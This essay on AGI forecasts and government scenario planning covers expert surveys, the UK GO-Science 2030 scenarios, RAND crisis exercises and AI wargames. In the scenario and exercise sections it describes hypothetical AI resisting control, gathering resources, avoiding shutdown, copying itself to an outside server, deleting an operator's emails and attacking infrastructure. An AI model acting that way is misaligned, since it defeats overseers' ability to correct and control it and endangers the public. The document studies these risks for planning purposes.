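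The finding depends on the range of systems the researchers described. Suppose the rapid description in the example had been of a much more powerful system, like Agent-5, and each of the four expected five more points of growth from it. The part of their disagreement due to which AI arrives would rise from 0.36 to 2.56, and the part due to its effects would stay at 0.64. Most of the disagreement would then be about AI progress, although nobody had changed their mind about how likely "rapid" was. Adding a fourth description in which AI stagnates might have a similar effect. The result therefore holds for AI between the slow and rapid descriptions, and AI 2027 forecasts AI well beyond that range.

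Respondents may also have pictured different systems despite the long description. One economist might read that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, imagine a much better chatbot, and forecast 3% growth. Another might take the words literally and forecast 10%. The decomposition would count their disagreement about what the AI can do as disagreement about its effects. Researchers could check for this by asking, for example, what share of an insurance company's staff the described system could replace if law and custom allowed it. Answers ranging from 10% to 90% would show that the economists had been forecasting the effects of different systems.

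Even with these reservations, the study gives good reason to doubt that a more accurate forecast of when AGI will arrive would settle many arguments about economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, could accept Amodei's whole description of his system and still expect decades of slow adoption.

### Dates for AGI in 2026

The institute asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system had to meet these conditions:

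- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This is a demanding standard. An AI that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but only 80% of architects would not count.

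Panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it does. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. News stories tend to omit this condition and report that "experts expect AGI by 2050". If a typical expert gives the condition an 80% chance of being met, and AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it is, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. It reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.

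Readers can also easily lose track of the definition. A footnote to the institute's own announcement describes AGI as a system that exceeds the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Quoting the footnote therefore attaches the date to a more capable system than the main definition requires, closer to "Superhuman" than to "Expert" on the scale of Morris and colleagues. Comparing 2050 with Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 would be just as misleading, because that date is only for an automated coder.

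Some researchers think AGI is already here when it is defined more loosely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that it already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The poll is small, and its respondents differ from the LEAP panel, so the definition may not explain all of the difference between the two sets of results. But the definition also affected answers within the poll, where only 5.9% said that superintelligence, defined as considerably better than the best human experts, existed.

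Forecasts for 2050 cannot be checked for decades, so the institute also asked about METR's time horizons. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours, already close to the forecast for the end of the year.

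The median expert also gave even odds that AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. If the horizon doubled only every six months from May 2026, as Greenblatt had assumed, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. So the experts were probably too cautious about software, and perhaps about AGI. But a model that reliably completes a day's programming is still far from outperforming the top tenth of professionals in every office job, so a three-year error about software doesn't imply a three-year error about AGI.

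## Imagined systems in government scenarios and crisis exercises

Researchers survey experts about how likely an imagined system is, or how it would affect the economy. Government planners often ask whether a policy would still work if the system existed, however likely that is. They can test the policy against several future scenarios, or have officials act out a crisis.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five futures. GO-Science wrote the scenarios with the government's AI Security Institute and its technology department, and hopes that all departments will use them as a shared baseline.

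### Three levels of capability in 2030

The set begins with three trajectories for the most capable general-purpose AI. Progress could slow because developers run short of computing power and good data, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply because AI automates AI research.

| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | As good as the average person at most cognitive tasks | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
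| Length of task | Days, in fields where a computer can check the result | A month or longer | Any length |
| Learning on the job | Basic, and it doesn't keep new skills | From stored knowledge and fairly regular retraining | Continuous |
| AI R&D | Speeds it up | Automates much of it, with diminishing returns | Automates it, so that each improvement speeds up the next |
| Robots | Repetitive work in factories | Some work in changing surroundings | Complex work in many industries |

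Only the take-off system is an imagined expert AI in the full sense. The system in the middle column far outperforms experts at programming and mathematics and can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but it is about average at most other things. GO-Science doesn't give any of the systems a speed multiplier or a definite number of copies, so readers can't calculate how many human-equivalent years of work they would do. The scenarios, rather than the trajectories, specify who owns the AI and what goals it has.

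The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, gives a similar range, in which progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. GO-Science differs mainly in that it includes no plateau. Even its lowest capability score means AI that is substantially better than in 2026, so a department that wants to know what happens if AI hardly improves has to write that scenario itself. Members of the LEAP panel likewise had no description of stagnation to choose.

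For software, the lower two trajectories may already underestimate AI progress. GO-Science cites METR's findings that in February 2026 AI could do tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, and that this length doubles about every seven months. At that rate, AI would be able to do a month of work, or about 170 hours, in spring 2028. In May, METR measured at least 16 hours, or two working days, while the slow trajectory has AI doing tasks that take days in 2030. GO-Science warns that such tests are weak evidence about messier jobs, for which the trajectories may still be reasonable. A department that employs mainly programmers should probably plan for faster progress than the slow trajectory.

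### Five scenarios on six axes

GO-Science first wrote a set of scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. They identified five factors that were important and very uncertain, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. GO-Science removed those that seemed implausible or contradictory, which left 13, and the experts then voted for the five they thought were the most varied and informative.

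In 2026 GO-Science kept broadly the same factors but separated job losses from AI adoption, bringing the total to six. It rewrote all the scenarios and replaced one. Staff from across government took part in workshops, and outside experts such as Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the Oxford computer scientist Mike Wooldridge gave advice or reviewed drafts.

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each axis. A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can use the best systems. A 5 for security means that AI does what its operators intend and misuse is fairly limited. A high score is not always desirable, since a 5 for job displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers.

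| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the Slow Burn scenario, AI shares fall sharply in 2028, employers are reluctant to give AI much freedom, and few people lose their jobs. In the Open Frontier scenario, AI is equally capable, but anyone can download models nearly as good as the best. Businesses benefit, and so do criminals, who attack faster than defenders can respond.

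GO-Science's scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share the same AI. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable while the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole jobs, only half the people they replace find new work, and two American companies take most of the profits. The job displacement score is 2 in Augmented Growth and 4 in Transformation Economy. GO-Science therefore agrees with Karger and colleagues' respondents that much of the uncertainty is about what people will do with a given AI.

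The take-off trajectory has only one scenario, much of which resembles *AI 2027*. From 2029, a partnership between the US government and American companies owns the best AI and directs "millions" of AI workers. During training, the AI acquired hidden goals of resisting control and gaining influence. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but officials dismiss the concern because China is close behind.

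Expert ability and misalignment therefore always come together in the set. If a department's plan fails in Take-Off, officials can't easily tell whether it failed because AI became expert at everything or because the AI had aims of its own. Someone who thinks developers will probably solve misalignment might also dismiss the whole scenario, including the unemployment, which would happen with obedient AI too. Take-Off replaces a scenario from the 2023 set that had a safety score of 4. GO-Science lowered the score to 1 when it merged that scenario with another about unpredictable AI. Officials can still separate expert ability from misalignment, because an annex describes the three trajectories on their own and suggests using them to write new scenarios.

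Loss of control can also happen without expert AI. In Open Frontier, rogue systems with a capability score of 1 gather resources and avoid shutdown. In Slow Burn, agents may delete an operator's emails or be taken over by hackers, but the damage stays limited. GO-Science published the scenarios a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Slow Burn now looks optimistic about security, because agents in 2026 had already done worse than delete emails.

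### How officials use the set

GO-Science gives no probabilities, and says the real future will mix elements of several scenarios. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. It recommends three kinds of exercise:

- In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.
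- In stress testing, they take a policy through all five scenarios and look for the points where it fails.
- In a test of shocks, they ask what happens if a policy fails, a trend stops or something unexpected occurs. For example, ministers may expect safety checks on AI to work, but nobody may be able to test a general-purpose system for every use.

The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios. It assumed that advanced AI will exist and asked how the health service would deploy it, govern it and gain from it. It extended Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off further into the future, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry to check whether the results were credible.

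Dropping the two slow scenarios makes sense for a study of what advanced AI would do to hospitals, but it hides the mistake of relying on AI that arrives later than expected. Suppose a hospital trains fewer radiologists because it expects AI to read most scans by 2030. The plan may look sensible in all three remaining scenarios. In Slow Burn, one of the dropped scenarios, the hospital would be short of radiologists for years because they take so long to train.

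### One policy in five futures

An invented example shows how a stress test works. An agency that pays unemployment benefit has 2,000 caseworkers and plans to stop hiring in 2027. By 2030, it wants AI agents from one American company to decide nearly all claims, with 200 caseworkers left to handle complaints.

| Scenario | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI still can't make sensitive judgements, so the agency has too few caseworkers. If its supplier was a start-up, it may have gone bankrupt in 2028. |
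| Open Frontier | Models that anyone can download would do the work more cheaply than the contract. Frequent cyberattacks interrupt payments. |
| Augmented Growth | AI handles most claims well, but computing power is scarce, and the remaining staff can't cope when the system fails. |
| Transformation Economy | AI handles claims well, but unemployment is as high as in a recession. Claims multiply while tax revenue falls, and the supplier can charge what it likes. |
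| Take-Off | Claims multiply here too. Staff approve decisions they can't follow, and the AI that makes the payments may have its own aims. |

The plan has problems in every scenario, though for different reasons. The planner then looks for changes that would help in several of them.

Keeping more caseworkers helps in all five scenarios. If 10,000 claims a week are urgent and a caseworker can decide 20 a week without AI, the agency needs 500 caseworkers to keep paying people whose rent is due. These caseworkers do the work AI can't in Slow Burn, and in the other scenarios they take over during a cyberattack, a shortage of computing power, a dispute with the supplier or an emergency shutdown. A contract that lets the agency change suppliers also helps in most scenarios, but less in Transformation Economy, where there are only two suppliers to choose from.

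Some measures are useful only in certain scenarios. Buying a data centre would help the agency in Augmented Growth but waste money in Slow Burn, where computing power is easy to rent. The agency could instead wait for a warning sign before buying, such as the price of computing time doubling within a year. It could prepare for a surge in claims in the same way, by drawing up a recruitment plan now and starting it when graduate vacancies fall sharply.

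Human approval of each payment would be a weaker safeguard in the Take-Off scenario, where people almost always approve what the AI recommends because they no longer understand the reasons. A fixed daily limit on payments, enforced by ordinary software outside the AI's control, would still work if the person approving payments had stopped paying attention.

A measure that helps in four scenarios out of five doesn't have an 80% chance of being useful, because experts chose the original five for variety and GO-Science has not estimated how likely each one is. A measure that helps only in Take-Off might also be the most valuable, if it prevents a much larger loss than the other measures do. To compare the measures by value, the agency would need estimates of frequency and loss like those that Carpenter and colleagues want from underwriters.

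### Acting out a crisis

In a crisis, ministers may have an hour to decide, may not know what is happening, and may disagree about who is in charge. Some organisations prepare for this by having people act out a crisis. In spring 2025, for example, Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day scenario exercise with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on the discussions that day among people from government, universities and business.

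RAND, an American research organisation, runs such exercises far more often. Girven, of RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Players usually play the president's most senior security advisers, with a RAND facilitator as national security adviser. They need no preparation, and the exercise takes two hours, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

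Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs of a crisis exercise set about a year in the future. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Everyone in the last group was an official.

In the first half of the exercise, an unknown attacker has struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. In the second half, set a week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer networks worldwide and taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

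In every run, players first argued about who was behind the attack, because their response depended on the answer. If China was behind it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces before China could act against Taiwan. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted an international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess at the start could rule out the right response later.

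Players therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who the attacker was. They suggested strengthening defences for military communications and essential services, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps correspond to the extra caseworkers in the benefits example.

The players also wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which ones those were and had no list of the connected machines in use across the country. They doubted that the government could shut the machines down. Companies own most of them, many come from abroad, and an off switch may not work once an attacker controls the software. Some players proposed building physical switches into the machines, and others raised concerns about civil rights.

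Once players knew the attacker was an AI, they wanted to strike back but had no clear idea how. Their suggestions ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Members of one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to coordinate any response. In two groups, players disagreed about whether the public should help. Some thought civilians could destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would also wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

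Smith and colleagues draw three priorities from these discussions. The government should be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly and trace an attack to its source, essential services should have secure backups, and officials should write a detailed response plan in advance.

RAND specifies only that the imagined AI in this scenario has spread widely and can control machines, and leaves out its skill, its speed and the number of copies. The lack of detail is a strength, because the need to identify an attacker doesn't depend on whether the AI matches Nobel Prize winners, and a criminal gang using 2026 models could create much the same confusion.

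### Players who build the AI themselves

Players of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about an AI race, help cause the crisis they face, whereas RAND's players respond to one written for them. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game typically has four teams, representing governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, lists the usual number of players as four to twelve, including doctoral students and staff of leading AI laboratories. A game takes about four hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed.

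What AI can do by the end of the game depends on what the teams develop, so the game has no single assumed AI system. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris played by former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told them that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

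*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years. It concludes that races to build AI are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. It also reports that players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last, and that computer security mattered a great deal. The facilitators had watched many more games than any player, but they also ran them, so their conclusions may partly reflect the rules and their own rulings. In the Paris game, for example, the moderator connected the export ban to the risk of invasion, and real Chinese leaders might react differently.

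The AI Futures Project's exercise makes much stronger assumptions about the technology. Players act out a world in which AI develops as fast as in *AI 2027* and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for a session at a community space, lists the roles as the US government, the leaders and the safety team of an AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays everyone else and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

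The most distinctive feature of some crisis exercises is that a person plays the AI. This player can lie, make deals and wait for an opportunity, whereas RAND's rogue agents follow a script. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a first-person account of playing a rogue AI. In some runs, the AI player draws the AI's goals at random from a set that includes harmless ones, so the other players can't be sure the AI is hostile.

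The organizers also vary the human side. In one version, the American president was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organizers expect a real president to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In another version, China's leaders were the worried and competent ones, and the AIs won easily. A participant in both games thought that China had much less leverage than the United States. Two games can't prove this, but they give analysts a reason to ask what China could do to slow American companies down if it wanted to.

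Kokotajlo and colleagues reportedly drew on about 25 such exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*, and players now start from the scenario's assumptions. A new game that ends much like the scenario is therefore weak evidence that the scenario is right. The exercise could be more useful for finding what the scenario missed, for example if players who know the story repeatedly find a new way to avoid its ending. The team also wants to reach many more players, and a forum post, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, asks for help building an online version.

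### What a game can and can't show

Exercises are good at exposing gaps in authority and missing information. Within two hours, players in RAND's exercise wanted to switch off dangerous machines and realized they didn't know who could do it. Although the attack was fictional, anyone can check that finding afterwards by asking which official has the legal power to order a shutdown and whether a list of the machines exists.

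Repeating a crisis exercise can't show how likely its scenario is. All four groups in Robot Insurgency faced a rogue AI because RAND had written one into the script. Smith and colleagues don't claim that the game shows how likely a rogue AI is. They chose the subject because experts often describe the possible damage as very large, and they think games are most useful when nobody yet understands how the parts of a problem fit together.

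The exercises also don't show that a proposed remedy would work. Players in Robot Insurgency said they needed to trace attacks faster, but none of them played a version in which they could. Smith and colleagues plan to run such versions. Suppose ten groups play the original and ten play a version in which they learn the attacker's identity within an hour. If seven of the original groups prepare for war with China and only one of the faster-tracing groups does, faster tracing probably prevents a dangerous mistake, at least among people like these players. If six of the faster-tracing groups also prepare for war, it helps much less than the players thought.

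The results of these exercises depend on who plays. RAND invited many of its players because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it. They may be quicker than a real cabinet to suspect a rogue AI or to cooperate with China against one. Players also know that nobody will die because of their decisions. Exercises are therefore better evidence of what information a group lacks than of what a president would choose.

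### Do imagined futures crowd out present harms?

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that stories about the future of AI can narrow the policies governments consider. They compare three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and calls for strict international control. The investor Marc Andreessen believes technology can solve any material problem and sees regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on the people current technology harms and wants communities to be able to refuse it.

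Oldenburg and Papyshev think these groups all make AI's course seem too fixed. A government expecting extinction will want central control, while one expecting abundance will want no rules. Neither will pay much attention to AI that already makes decisions in policing, health care and finance with little democratic oversight. They also criticise some scholars of present harms for describing these harms as so deeply rooted that reform seems pointless.

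One manifesto from each group can show what that group wants, but not that a government changed its policy because of it. Oldenburg and Papyshev claim only that such stories could enter policy-making. They also cite a study of official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. The study is better evidence that governments share these assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions displaced other work.

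The objection partly applies to GO-Science. Using five futures is a reasonable protection against believing in just one, and in backcasting, officials choose the future they want. But AI keeps improving in all five, and none of the six axes measures unfair treatment or surveillance. GO-Science acknowledges that the axes don't focus on effects on society and suggests that officials add those effects. In the benefits example, the stress test revealed problems with suppliers, cyberattacks and rogue AI. But it didn't prompt the agency to check whether its present software wrongly refuses claims from people with poor English, which could already be hurting thousands of claimants.

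Planners can answer that governments don't choose their crises. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans. Smith and colleagues likewise expect the United States to make much of its AI policy in response to particular incidents, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for all of them in advance. If so, the government can only choose whether to do some preparation before a crisis happens.

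Much of the preparation would also help with present problems. Backup systems for hospitals are already useful against criminals. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on another RAND exercise. Its proposals include better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural epidemic. GO-Science advises officials not to fixate on AGI, because AI could transform society well before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

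This answer works well for measures like those, and for exercises that take two hours of an official's time. It works less well for expensive or drastic measures that make sense only against one imagined system, such as weapons for destroying electronics across a whole region. It also doesn't address the risk that imagined systems will distract officials from present problems. An agency's managers may find a rogue AI more interesting than a backlog of wrongly refused claims, and they can more easily forget those claims if a stress test has no question about them. GO-Science could easily correct this by adding an axis for how fairly AI treats people and scoring it for the present year as well as for 2030.
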